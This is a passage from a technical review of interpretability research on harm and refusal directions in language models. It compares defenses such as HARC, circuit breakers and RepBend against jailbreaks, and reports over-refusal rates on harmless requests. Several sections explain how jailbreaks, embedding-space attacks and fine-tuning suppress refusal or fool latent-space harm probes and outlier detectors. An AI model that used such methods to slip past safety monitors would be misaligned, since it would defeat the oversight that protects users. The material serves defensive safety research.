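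Llorente-Saguer scored detection of harmful prompts by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Directions fitted on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts averaged 0.982, and removing refusal changed the score by no more than 0.003. Base models did almost as well as chat models, which suggests that models acquire much of the harm signal before any refusal training. If so, coupling would tie refusal to a signal that already exists and is fairly hard to train away by accident.

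But these averages overstate how well the detectors perform. At a 1% false positive rate, the same directions detected 79.7% of harmful prompts, and one nine-billion-parameter guard classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 detected only 30%. All the prompts were in English, single-turn and undisguised.

### How many harm directions there are

A detector can work well even if the model has other harm signals that the detector doesn't use. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. Refusal therefore looks like the more convenient single target for an attacker. A single harmfulness direction averaged over many categories may represent some of them poorly, and an attacker who learns to hide one kind of harm has not necessarily learned to hide the others.

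The direction a researcher finds also depends on how they read the activations. Llorente-Saguer compared two readings from the same layer of four chat models. One took the largest value of each activation across the prompt's tokens, and the other used only the last template token. The resulting directions were about 73 degrees apart (a cosine similarity of 0.3), but each separated harmful from harmless prompts well when applied to the other reading, with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99.

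Part of that angle may reflect the difference between harm and refusal, because Arditi and colleagues find the refusal direction by reading the last template token. In a more telling test, Llorente-Saguer removed the best direction from the token-maximum reading and fitted a new one to what remained. The average AUROC fell to 0.598, and in the two Qwen models it fell almost to chance. Removing the last-token direction instead barely affected detection from the token maxima. So the signal is concentrated along one direction within a given reading, but removing that direction doesn't remove the signal from the other reading.

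Llorente-Saguer concludes that the direction a probe finds is specific to how the probe reads the model's activations, not a unique feature of the model. A defender might therefore use a second method of reading them to catch what the first misses. But these tests used stored activations, so they show only what a detector could still read after a direction is removed. They don't show what the model itself relies on, or whether one input could fool both methods.

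Harmful and harmless test prompts can also differ in ways unrelated to harm. In the collections that Llorente-Saguer used to fit the directions, the harmful prompts all ended in a full stop and the harmless ones mostly didn't. Punctuation alone separated the two groups almost perfectly, so Llorente-Saguer removed it. Studies that read the last token of an instruction need to be especially careful, since that token may be the full stop.

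The layer matters as well as the position. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (Yona, Sarid and colleagues, 2025) found that context alone can change whether a model represents a word as harmful, and that this representation differs between early and late layers.

### Several routes to refusal

Whether refusal is really one-dimensional matters for coupling, because a refusal mechanism that doesn't depend on the harm signal could stop an attack that fools it. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. They found whole regions of directions that control refusal, which they call cones. With directions b₁ to b_N at right angles to one another, a cone contains every mixture

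r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no weight λ is negative and at least one is positive. In two dimensions this is a quarter of a plane. If "north" and "east" both control refusal, so does every direction between them. The cones had up to five dimensions in all the models tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Within the Qwen family, larger models supported cones of more dimensions.

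A five-dimensional cone doesn't imply five separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction from the activations and found that a second, at right angles to it, also weakened in later layers. Removing a direction doesn't immediately change the activations along another at right angles to it, but later layers compute their activations from the altered ones. They therefore proposed a stricter standard: two directions are independent only if removing either one leaves the activations just as closely aligned with the other at every layer.

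Several directions met that standard and still affected refusal, although each new one tended to have a weaker effect. In Gemma 2 2B the effects added up, and removing enough of these directions together suppressed more refusals than removing the one found by Arditi and colleagues' method. Someone with the model's weights could also find text inputs that lowered the signal along at least one of the directions, and these inputs produced harmful answers 36% of the time. The directions are therefore not just a by-product of editing activations by hand.

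In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared different reasons for refusing by deriving directions from 11 sets of prompts. The sets covered unsafe requests as well as requests that are too vague, exceed the model's abilities or presuppose that it has a body. Cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles.

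Steering along any of these directions still had about the same effect on how often the model refused, but the style of refusal varied from moral objections to professional disclaimers to short expressions of confusion. The steering strengths in the main comparison pushed most refusal rates close to 100% on both harmful and harmless prompts, which leaves little room for differences to appear. But Joad and colleagues report the same trade-off at lower strengths, so the similarity is probably not just a ceiling effect.

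Removing directions had less uniform effects. Without the direction for safety refusals, models largely stopped refusing unsafe requests but still declined 30% to 50% of the requests in the non-safety categories. These remaining refusals were mostly for vague or impossible requests and would do little to stop a clear request for something dangerous. Joad and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, with only a few active at a time, and found a small core of features shared by all kinds of refusal and a long tail of specialised ones. The shared core supports part of the original one-direction account.

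None of these experiments can rule out another route to refusal. Suppose a model refuses whenever either of two features is active. Strengthening the first makes it refuse, but this gives no evidence about the second. If the second is active only on kinds of request missing from the test set, removing the first will stop every refusal in the experiment, and the first will look necessary when it isn't. Related backup mechanisms do exist. Joad and colleagues cite work by Prakash and colleagues on "hydra" features, which stay dormant until earlier refusal features are suppressed. Wollschläger and colleagues say they cannot exclude undiscovered regions that also control refusal.

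The evidence on the harm signal has the same gap. Reply inversion shows that the harmfulness direction can change a model's verdict on a request, but the verdict may also depend on other things. A one-word verdict also doesn't show whether the model could write a competent harmful answer while the signal is low.

### Refusal and the model's persona

Even a strong refusal signal may not lead to a refusal. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found a direction associated with a compliant persona by comparing a model told to be compliant with the same model told to be the opposite. They steered two chat models along this direction as the models responded to 313 harmful requests. The refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

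In Llama, the persona direction had a cosine similarity of −0.18 with the refusal direction, so it is not simply the opposite of refusal, which would score −1. The fall in refusals overstates the harm done, because only 42.2% of the steered Llama's outputs complied, while 56.2% were incoherent or otherwise degraded. Some of the fall may be due to general damage to the model.

Zhong and Li argue against that explanation with a control. When they removed the persona direction from the activations, Llama's refusal rate returned to 96.8%, whereas removing a random direction left it at 1.6%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they removed the direction at the same layer where they had added it, which mostly undoes the steering. Removing it at a slightly later layer is a better test, and that brought the refusal rate back to 85.9%. Removing it later still brought the rate to only 49.8%.

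Zhong and Li also found that adding the refusal direction in an early layer didn't restore refusals, while adding it in late layers restored some. They conclude that the model computes that the request should be refused, but the persona prevents the refusal. This is plausible, but they inserted the persona direction between the early and late layers, so their intervention partly determined where the effect would appear. Both models are also fairly small, and Zhong and Li identify a direction that affects refusal without tracing the mechanism behind it.

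If the finding holds more widely, it exposes a weakness in coupling refusal to the harm signal by training. A harmful request could raise the harm signal, and the harm signal could raise the refusal signal as intended, but the model could still comply because a later step in the computation interfered. An attacker would then not need to alter the harm signal. A rule that blocks the reply whenever a probe detects harm avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the model to refuse.

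### Whether findings carry over to other jailbreaks and models

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Field and Casper tested whether successful jailbreaks have something in common inside a model. They collected 10,800 attempts on Gemma 7B, made by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, and trained probes to predict from the prompt's activations which attempts would succeed. Guessing would be right half the time, because successes and failures were equal in number. On attack methods included in training, a linear probe was right 93% of the time and a small neural network 87%.

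They then left one method out of the training data and tested the probes on it, repeating this for each of the nine methods that had succeeded more than 10% of the time. Average accuracy fell to 64% for the linear probes and 59% for the neural networks, and on some methods the probes did worse than guessing. A probe can evidently learn to recognize successful jailbreaks of the kinds it was trained on without learning anything general about jailbreaks.

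The result suggests that different jailbreaks succeed through different internal features, which would make it hard to block them all by detecting one shared mechanism. It also gives some support for monitoring the harm signal instead, if that signal stays high across methods. The result doesn't show that harm probes fail on unfamiliar attacks, because Kirch and colleagues were predicting whether a jailbreak would succeed. Every request in their data was harmful, so an ideal harm probe would have flagged the successes and failures alike. The experiment used one layer of one model, and some of the held-out tests contained only about 60 to 100 prompts.

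Results from one model may not apply even to a near-copy. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to models from 75 pretraining runs, three on each of 25 datasets, and repeated it with the examples in a different order. Two models from the same pretraining run failed to refuse nearly the same prompts (correlation 0.984), while the correlation for models from separate runs on the same data was 0.811. After a new pretraining run, the most effective of 91 jailbreak templates stayed the same only 27% of the time.

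These models had at most a billion parameters, and Chang and colleagues measured refusals, not harm or refusal directions. Still, they point out that studies of refusal directions examine a single trained copy of each model. A finding that a jailbreak lowers the refusal signal but leaves the harm signal high could be partly an accident of that copy.

### Harm spread over a conversation

An attacker can also split a harmful request across several fairly innocent-looking messages. The harm signal might then depend on the latest message, an earlier one or the whole history, so where to read it is less obvious than in a single prompt. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) ran three automated attack frameworks on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B and tracked the signal from turn to turn.

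Harmful conversations became easier to tell from benign ones as they went on, mainly in the model's middle and late layers. The separation was clearest when the model received the entire conversation, and it generally shrank when the researchers removed the earlier turns or merged everything into a single message. Directions derived from single prompts were less consistent than those derived from the final turns of conversations. A probe trained on isolated prompts may therefore do badly in a long exchange even though the harm signal is present.

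Husieva and Alvarez also found that the harmfulness directions were only weakly aligned with their stand-in for refusal, a direction separating successful attacks from failed ones. They interpret this to mean that the harm signal gets clearer under these attacks but the model still fails to refuse, so the attacks don't work by hiding harm from the model. Coupling refusal to the harm signal should help most in this situation.

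The harmfulness directions differed between attack frameworks, and a direction from one framework usually worked best on that framework's own conversations. Husieva and Alvarez suggest that the attacks take different routes through activation space. But each direction may partly reflect the style of the software that wrote the conversations. Husieva and Alvarez acknowledge that later turns may be easier to classify simply because attackers become more explicit. They did not alter any signals to see whether the attacks would fail.

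Earlier work found the opposite in activations from the model's replies. Husieva and Alvarez describe a study by Bullwinkel and colleagues of five hand-built conversations with Llama 3 8B, in which the model's representation of its own final answer drifted towards the region for harmless text. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that this drift explains why circuit breakers fail against such attacks. Both findings could be true, since the signal could rise at the end of the user's message and then fall in the reply. In that case, a defence that reads only the reply would miss conversations that a probe on the user's messages could catch.

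## Models trained to refuse on their own harm signal, tested with standard jailbreaks

HARC, the coupling method introduced earlier, reads the harm signal both at the end of the user's message and in the reply. Chua and colleagues developed it after measuring how jailbreaks affect the harm and refusal signals in two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

### What jailbreaks do to the two signals

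In Llama, plain harmful requests raised both the harm signal and the refusal signal, and harmless requests raised neither. Jailbreaks that give the model a persona left the harm signal high but lowered the refusal signal. PAIR, which uses another language model to reword the request, pushed the harm signal below its level for harmless requests but raised the refusal signal. Requests disguised as code (CodeAttack) lowered both signals almost to their levels for harmless requests.

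Oddly, the PAIR jailbreaks succeeded even though the model's refusal signal was active, so a raised refusal signal is evidently not always enough to make the model refuse. The pattern is also less clear in Qwen, where persona and rewording jailbreaks worked although both signals stayed moderate to high.

Chua and colleagues then measured both signals in the replies, using new directions computed from activations averaged over the first 32 tokens. They subtracted harmless replies from harmful ones to get the harm direction, and harmful replies from refusals to get the refusal direction. Persona and rewording jailbreaks raised both signals about as much as plain harmful replies did, even where the harm signal had been low after the prompt. Code jailbreaks produced a weaker signal. The researchers conclude that the model often recognises harmful content while writing it, but too late to change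 course. Their comparison uses the reply token where each kind of text gave its strongest signal, so it shows that recognition occurs at some point, but not that it lasts.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, found similar evidence without using directions. They had noticed that jailbroken models sometimes add a disclaimer after harmful content, so at points during a reply they added the opening of a disclaimer and measured how likely the model was to continue with "illegal and unethical". In an unmodified Qwen 2.5 7B, this likelihood separated harmful replies from harmless ones much better while the model was writing than at the end, though the two groups still overlapped. With some extra training for the model that does the checking, the defence stopped an average of 95.1% of attempts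 across seven jailbreak methods, compared with 31.0% for Qwen alone.

How well a probe detects harm seems to depend heavily on which tokens in the reply it reads. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), Zhang, Estornell and colleagues inserted the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply and read the activations there. Linear probes on those tokens distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy in several model families. In Llama 3.1 8B, as the reply got longer, harmful and harmless conversations became easier to separate at the inserted tokens but harder to separate at the last token the model had written. A model may therefore hold evidence of harm that has little effect on its choice of the next word, and HARC is an attempt to increase that effect.

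### How the training works

HARC starts from an ordinary chat model and trains a small set of added weights, about 1% of the size of Llama 3.1 8B. Each batch contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. For each request, HARC computes two cosine similarities. One, p_harm, compares the activations at the last token of the instruction with the harm direction. The other, p_ref, compares the activations at the template token after the instruction with the refusal direction. The penalty for a harmful request is

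L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is a margin, set at 0.5. A signal that reaches the margin adds nothing to the penalty. If a harmful request gives p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1, the penalty is 0 + 0.4, and all the pressure falls on the refusal signal. For a harmless request, the penalty is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which pushes both signals down to zero or below. HARC applies the same formulas to the reply, using the reply directions and the average over the first 32 tokens.

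Two further terms act on the model's output. The first trains it to produce refusal text for harmful requests. The second penalises any difference between the trained and original models' next-word probabilities in harmless conversations. The second term preserves ordinary behaviour, and it has ten times the weight of every other term because Chua and colleagues consider general ability the easiest thing to damage.

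HARC applies the signal penalties only at a few layers, which it chooses with a score:

score = (1 − |cos(harm, refusal)| in the prompt) × (1 − |cos(harm, refusal)| in the reply) × |cos(prompt harm, reply harm)| × |cos(prompt refusal, reply refusal)|

A layer scores well if harm and refusal have clearly different directions there and each keeps roughly the same direction from prompt to reply. The score is the product of four factors, so one low factor is enough to rule a layer out. For example, factors of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 give a score of 0.23, but if the second falls to 0.05, the score drops to 0.02. Training begins with the two best layers and expands to four over the first 1,000 steps. The final four were layers 25 to 28 of 32 in Llama and 21 to 24 of 28 in Qwen.

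Training also changes the activations, so directions measured at the start gradually stop fitting the model. Every 200 steps, HARC measures the directions again, mixes them with the old ones (30% new, 70% old), and rescales the result to length one. It then chooses the layers again.

### A causal link or joint activation

Although the penalty is called "coupling", it has no interaction term between the harm and refusal signals. In the example above, the pressure on the refusal signal would be the same if p_harm were 0.1 instead of 0.6. The dataset's label for the request, not the model's own harm signal, determines the direction of the pressure. Training could therefore succeed by teaching two separate mechanisms to respond to the same requests.

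The model's structure also prevents the harm signal at layer 27 from affecting the refusal signal at layer 27, because HARC reads the refusal signal at a later token and information moves between tokens only from one layer to the next. The harm signal could affect refusal at layer 28, so a causal link is possible, but an earlier common source that activates both signals would satisfy the penalty just as well.

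After training, the harm and refusal directions were closer together in the trained layers and later layers. Chua and colleagues present this as the intended effect. It could also mean that the model now represents the two concepts along a partly shared direction, so an input that lowers one signal would tend to lower the other. In the earlier example of 100 attacks, up to 60 succeeded in this situation instead of 40.

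Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by lowering the harm signal in a HARC-trained model, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the refusal signal falls. The published experiments compare signals before and after training but don't include this test. In Reblitz-Richardson's swapping experiment on the untouched OLMo-3, about three-quarters of the total influence on refusal came from outside the model's moral representations, which include the harm signal. If something similar holds after HARC training, the refusal signal has other causes, and lowering the harm signal might not switch it off.

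### Results against standard jailbreaks

Chua and colleagues tested four kinds of jailbreak on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set. PAIR rewords requests, PAP uses persuasion, DeepInception puts requests inside a fictional story and CodeAttack disguises them as code. The attackers had no access to the model's internals and did not tailor their attacks to the defence.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same models with circuit breakers and with RepBend, a related method from *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025). They also tested ordinary fine-tuning on refusals and the conditional steering method of Lee and colleagues. False refusals in the table come from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

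| | Llama: mean attack success | Llama: CodeAttack | Llama: false refusals | Qwen: mean attack success | Qwen: CodeAttack | Qwen: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.430 | 0.350 | 0.109 | 0.632 | 0.417 | 0.091 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 0.157 | 0.455 | 0.239 | 0.257 | 0.505 | 0.339 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.120 | 0.277 | 0.113 | 0.509 | 0.392 | 0.057 |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 0.295 | 0.878 | 0.019 | 0.025 | 1.000 |
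| Conditional steering | 0.355 | 0.343 | 0.283 | 0.589 | 0.402 | 0.126 |
| HARC | 0.092 | 0.290 | 0.035 | 0.133 | 0.340 | 0.026 |

HARC has the best overall balance in this table. It cut mean attack success by almost four-fifths in both models and reduced false refusals by about two-thirds, while average scores on general ability tests barely changed. On a second set of requests, CoCoNot, false refusals fell in Qwen but rose slightly in Llama, from 0.074 to 0.081. Its advantage over circuit breakers is small in Llama, where circuit breakers did slightly better against code jailbreaks. The advantage is large only in Qwen, where the researchers had trouble getting circuit breakers to train well.

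According to the paper's appendix, the attack success figures are rescaled average scores, not the share of requests that succeeded. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers rescaled the average as (mean − 1)/4. If every reply scored 2, which the scoring guide reserves for warnings and general information, the result would be 0.25 even though no reply gave the attacker what they wanted. HARC's 0.290 against code jailbreaks could therefore come from 29 full answers and 71 refusals per 100 requests, or from a large number of vague replies.

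The paper's main text instead describes counting a reply as a success if the judge labels it compliant, and the reported scores leave some doubt about which rule was used where. With 100 requests, the rescaled score moves in steps of 0.0025. All eight of HARC's scores for individual attacks on the two small models are whole hundredths, compared with 7 of 48 for the original models and the competing methods. HARC's scores may simply have been rounded. But if they counted only full successes, they would look better than a rescaled average of the same replies.

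Scoring is unlikely to account for the whole effect. HARC's scores for larger models include values between whole hundredths, and mean attack success still fell from 0.618 to 0.064 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.523 to 0.148 in Qwen 2.5 72B. But the improvement in false refusals did not carry over to these models. On XSTest, the false refusal rate rose from 0.048 to 0.065 in the larger Llama and from 0.004 to 0.035 in the larger Qwen. On CoCoNot, it rose from 0.027 to 0.148 in the larger Qwen.

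### Whether coupling made attacks easier

HARC made models harder to attack with standard jailbreaks. This result bears mainly on the claim that a coupled model is easier to attack than an uncoupled one. PAIR is the most relevant case because it lowered the harm signal in the original Llama. With HARC, PAIR's score dropped from 0.470 to 0.060. If coupling had simply made refusal fall whenever the harm signal fell, PAIR should have kept working or improved.

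But after HARC training, PAIR's prompts no longer lowered the harm signal and moved into the same region as plain harmful requests. HARC had improved the model's recognition of these prompts, so the result doesn't show what a HARC-trained model does when an attack keeps the signal low.

Code jailbreaks come closer to answering that. After training, they still looked almost harmless in both models, in the prompt and in the reply, and their scores fell only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen. This gives some support to the claim that realistic attackers can hide harm from the signal, since these attackers used ordinary text and weren't trying to hide it. It also suggests that hiding harm can be enough to get an answer, though scores of about 0.3 mean it often isn't.

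Chua and colleagues attribute the weak effect to code jailbreaks having little harm signal to amplify. The activations from these jailbreaks lie almost at right angles to both directions, and the paper states that the training pressure shrinks as an input's component along a direction shrinks. That claim about training pressure doesn't follow from the penalty, because cosine similarity is most sensitive to a push along a direction when the activations are at right angles to it. A simpler explanation is that the training data contained none of the code prompts used in the test. HARC learned to strengthen its response to features of plain harmful requests, and requests disguised as code may have few of those features.

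HARC worked much better against code jailbreaks in Llama 3.1 70B, reducing their score from 0.688 to 0.242. Larger models may be better at detecting harm in disguised requests, which would give the training more to generalise from. This is only a guess, because the paper reports attack scores for the larger models but not how the jailbreaks affected their harm signals.

### How much of the improvement came from coupling

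HARC also trains the model on refusal text, which would help even without coupling. To separate the effects, Chua and colleagues added one part of the training at a time and tested against three of the four jailbreaks.

| | Llama: mean attack success | Llama: CodeAttack | Qwen: mean attack success | Qwen: CodeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.492 | 0.350 | 0.631 | 0.417 |
| Refusal text and preservation of ordinary behaviour | 0.233 | 0.390 | 0.400 | 0.490 |
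| Same, plus signal penalty on the prompt | 0.120 | 0.270 | 0.147 | 0.270 |
| Same, plus signal penalty on the reply | 0.113 | 0.220 | 0.217 | 0.330 |
| Both penalties (HARC) | 0.120 | 0.290 | 0.173 | 0.340 |

If each part of the training is credited with the reduction that followed when it was added, the signal penalties account for about 30% of the total reduction in Llama and half in Qwen. The rest came from training that did not involve the harm signal. However, refusal training without the penalties made code jailbreaks more successful than they were against the original model. Adding the penalties to that training reduced the CodeAttack score by 0.10 in Llama and 0.15 in Qwen, so coupling did more against code jailbreaks than the comparison with the original model suggests.

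The researchers added a penalty on the reply to catch attacks that hide harm in the prompt. But in both models, the version with both penalties did slightly worse against code jailbreaks than the versions with either penalty alone. It made fewer false refusals than the version with only the prompt penalty, with a clear difference in Qwen (0.026 against 0.057) and a very small one in Llama (0.035 against 0.039). The researchers trained the version with both penalties three times and got similar results, but they appear to have trained the other versions only once, so small differences between versions may be noise.

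Later training can weaken HARC's protection. Chua and colleagues followed HARC with preference training, which teaches a model to favour safe replies over unsafe ones. This cut mean attack success from 0.092 to 0.015 in Llama but raised it from 0.133 to 0.260 in Qwen, even though all 3,000 training examples were meant to make the model safer. PAIR's success rate against Qwen rose from 0.140 to 0.350. A developer who trains a model in several stages would need to check that the coupling remains after each stage.

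### Circuit breakers and their original results

Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers, which target the activations behind harmful output, on two sets of text. The first contained harmful replies, mostly without the requests that prompted them, because including the requests would make the model's activations reflect refusal instead of harm. The second contained ordinary conversations, harmless requests that sound dangerous and, for Llama, correct refusals.

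On harmful text, the penalty is max(0, cos(new activations, original activations)), which reaches zero when the new activations are at right angles to the old ones. If the original activations were (3, 4), then (4, 3) would give a penalty of 0.96 and (4, −3) a penalty of zero. On the other set of text, the penalty is the distance between new and original activations, which preserves ordinary behaviour. Training starts with all the weight on the harmful-text penalty and ends with equal weight on both.

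The penalty targets harmful replies rather than particular attacks, so it should also work against unfamiliar attacks, provided the model can't write the same harmful content from activations unlike those in training.

In the 2024 tests, the average attack success rate across plain requests and nine kinds of attack fell from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama 3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral 7B. Even embedding-space attacks on Llama fell from 80.4% to 9.6%. Scores on general ability tests dropped by less than 1%, but refusals of ordinary WildChat conversations rose from 2.2% to 6.2% in Llama. When the researchers trained on only one category of harm, robustness in other categories depended largely on how similar they were to it. The tests covered only single messages, and multi-turn attacks have since got past this kind of defence.

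Zou and colleagues also tested whether reading the harm signal would work as well as circuit breakers. They trained probes on the same data and stopped the reply if the probe's score for any token crossed a threshold, which they set to give about the same rate of false refusals as circuit breakers. In Llama, over plain requests and four attacks, average attack success was 32.6% with refusal training alone, 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural network probe and 3.1% with circuit breakers. Monitoring achieved most of the benefit without changing the model. However, the attackers did not know about the probes, and the researchers warn that attacks aimed at a probe can easily defeat it.

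### Why RepBend and conditional steering did so badly

RepBend uses a similar idea but pushes harder. With M as the original model and M′ as the trained one, its loss is

L = ½‖v_s‖ − α‖v_u‖ − β · similarity + γ · KL(M, M′)

Here v_s is the change in activations on safe text and v_u is the change on unsafe text. Training keeps v_s small and makes v_u large. The similarity term pulls the activations for unsafe prompts towards one another, so that the model refuses consistently instead of producing random text. The last term preserves word probabilities on safe prompts. A circuit breaker's penalty falls to zero once the new activations are at a right angle to the original ones, whereas RepBend keeps pushing them further away.

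In the comparison with HARC, models trained with RepBend let through few attacks, but Llama refused 88% of harmless XSTest requests and Qwen refused all of them. Yousefpour and colleagues, who developed RepBend, found no such problem. In their tests on Llama 3 8B, it reduced average attack success from 34.0% to 3.1%, while the share of XSTest requests that the model answered fell only from 85.1% to 84.1%. The slight difference in base models can hardly explain the gap. Chua and colleagues probably tested a badly tuned copy of RepBend. Yousefpour and colleagues warn that the method is sometimes sensitive to its loss weights, and the formula Chua and colleagues give for their version also squares the distances, which would strengthen the push on unsafe text as activations move further away.

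Results for circuit breakers vary in the same way. When Yousefpour and colleagues retrained them on Llama 3 8B, embedding-space attacks succeeded 41.7% of the time, more than four times the rate in the original paper. The circuit-breaker version of Llama released by the method's creators was a stronger defense overall, but it answered only 52.4% of harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks, compared with 92.0% for the original model. Rankings of these methods seem to depend heavily on who did the training and which harmless requests they used.

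Conditional steering is the only method in the comparison built so that a harm condition switches refusal on. Lee and colleagues derived that condition from 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and an equal number of harmless ones, then searched for the layer and threshold that best separated them. In Hermes 2 Pro, the check was at layer 7, much earlier than the layers HARC trains. Once the condition is met, the system keeps adding the refusal direction for the rest of the reply.

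In the HARC paper, conditional steering lowered the mean success rate of jailbreaks on Llama only from 0.430 to 0.355 and more than doubled false refusals. But the paper's appendix describes only the refusal direction, its strength and the layers where it was added, and doesn't mention a harm condition. Without one, this would be ordinary steering, which is known to cause false refusals, so the result is poor evidence of how well refusal works when a harm signal controls it.

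Lee and colleagues also showed that designers can store separate conditions for categories such as hate speech and crime planning, and trigger refusal if any of them is met. That might make the harm signal less of a single point of attack, since a request that evades one condition could still meet another. However, they tested this method only on plain prompts.

### What a stronger attacker could do

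Chua and colleagues did not test attacks designed with knowledge of HARC, and they write that such tests are necessary before anyone makes strong claims about deployment. An attacker who knew about HARC could target the coupled directions or the trained layers. The hardest case for coupling is still a request that never registers as harmful. As one remedy, they suggest including disguised requests, such as those written as code, when measuring the directions. This would extend the defence to known disguises but might not help with new ones.

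The researchers tested an attacker who has the weights and can train the model further. About 160 harmful examples were enough to return the HARC-trained Llama to its original behaviour, roughly the same number as for ordinary refusal fine-tuning. Circuit breakers still gave partial protection until about 400. The researchers think HARC is easy to undo because it changes the model only narrowly, which they also think is why it does little harm to the model's abilities and adds few false refusals. Users of a hosted model normally can't retrain it, but when the weights are public, HARC adds almost no protection against someone willing to do so.

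### Training refusal to survive the loss of a direction

Other training methods try to make refusal depend less on any one direction. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes DeepRefusal, which randomly removes the refusal direction during training so that the model has to learn to refuse without it. Code jailbreaks on Llama 3 8B succeeded 46.7% of the time when training never removed the direction, 14.0% when it removed it with probability 0.1, and 0.4% when it always removed it. Across the same three settings, the false refusal rate rose from 20.0% to 22.0% and then to 49.5%. The scoring differs from HARC's, so the numbers aren't comparable, but they show that training can greatly reduce code jailbreaks without strengthening a harm direction.

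*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for training a model to refuse in several ways. The method finds a direction whose removal stops the model refusing, trains the model to refuse without it, and repeats the process, each time removing all the directions found so far. An attacker who suppresses one or two of these directions should still get a refusal. However, the method protects only the refusal signal, not the recognition of harm that comes before it. If all the new ways of refusing depend on the same harm signal, an attack that makes a harmful request register as harmless could still defeat them all.

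## Attacks aimed at the harm signal itself

Code jailbreaks keep the harm signal low more or less by accident, but an attacker who knows about the signal can try to lower it on purpose. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues tested such attacks in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*.

The researchers fitted several detectors to Llama 3 8B. Some were probes trained to separate harmful from harmless text. Others were outlier detectors, which were trained only on activations from ordinary harmless text and flagged anything unusual. Each detector used activations from either the last token of the prompt or every token of the reply, and most combined scores from several layers. The researchers measured recall with thresholds set to flag at most 1% of harmless conversations.

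### How the probes did on ordinary jailbreaks

The probes' training data contained no jailbreaks. Bailey and colleagues tested the probes on seven kinds of jailbreak, keeping only attempts that had produced a harmful answer. The table shows average recall across the seven kinds.

| Probe | Reading the prompt | Reading the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 40% | 72% |
| Linear, learned from examples | 84% | 95% |
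| Small neural network | 90% | 96% |

The learned probes usually caught 90% or more of each kind. Difference of means, which HARC uses to find its directions, did much worse. When applied to the prompt, it caught 0.4% of the requests reworded by PAIR, while the neural network caught 83%. Chua and colleagues had found that PAIR pushes the harm signal in Llama 3.1 below its level for harmless requests. That result may partly reflect how they measured the signal, since a better probe could still find evidence of harm in much the same place.

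### What targeted attacks achieved

In the strongest tests, the attacker had the model's weights and used embedding-space attacks. These often cut a probe's recall from 100% to 0% while about 90% of the jailbreaks still worked. A single alteration worked on requests that weren't used to design it. The outlier detectors failed too. To show how much control an attacker can have, Bailey and colleagues made the harm scores across layers and tokens form a QR code that linked to their website, while the model wrote a harmful answer.

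These results rule out one of the two extremes described earlier, in which only activations along a single harmfulness direction can lead to harmful output. At least in this model, activations that the probe classifies as harmless can also lead to a harmful answer.

Attacks using text were less effective. The attacker could see the model's output scores and the detector's score but not the activations. Recall fell for every probe, but probes that read the reply still caught some attacks, and fewer jailbreaks worked. The researchers found no single piece of text that worked across requests. One standard automated method failed altogether, and the one that succeeded needed long runs.

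The text tests also covered only 20 requests, so even a probe that missed all 20 could have a true recall as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Bailey and colleagues expect better methods to produce stronger text attacks, which seems likely because theirs were an early attempt. So far, the embedding results show that obfuscated activations exist, and the text results show that some attackers can produce at least some of them with text.

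### Fooling one detector by attacking another

Bailey and colleagues also tested whether an attack designed for one detector would fool the others.

| Target of the attack | Also fooled | Mostly still worked |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the prompt | Other probes on the prompt | Probes on the reply, outlier detectors |
| Probe on the reply | Probes on the prompt | Outlier detectors |
| Outlier detector on the prompt | Probes on the prompt | Probes on the reply |

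The two-number example from the first section helps explain the pattern. The average harmless prompt was at (1, 1). An attack that reaches (20, −15) scores 0, so it gets past a probe whose threshold is 3.9, the midpoint between the harmless and harmful averages. But the point is so far from ordinary harmless activations that an outlier detector would flag it. To avoid being flagged, an attack has to stay close to (1, 1), where it will also score well below 3.9. Bailey and colleagues offer a similar explanation but call the geometry speculative.

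These results support the earlier expectation that a second probe on the prompt would add little to the first. An outlier detector on the prompt looks like a better addition, but only if the attacker targets the probe. An attacker who knows about both can target the outlier detector and probably fool the probe as a side effect. A probe on the reply is a more promising addition to an outlier detector on the prompt, although an attacker with access to the weights could try to fool both at once.

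Transfer also makes it less useful to keep a detector's design secret, because an attacker who guesses wrongly about which detector is in use may still beat it.

### An attack on circuit breakers that also fooled separate probes

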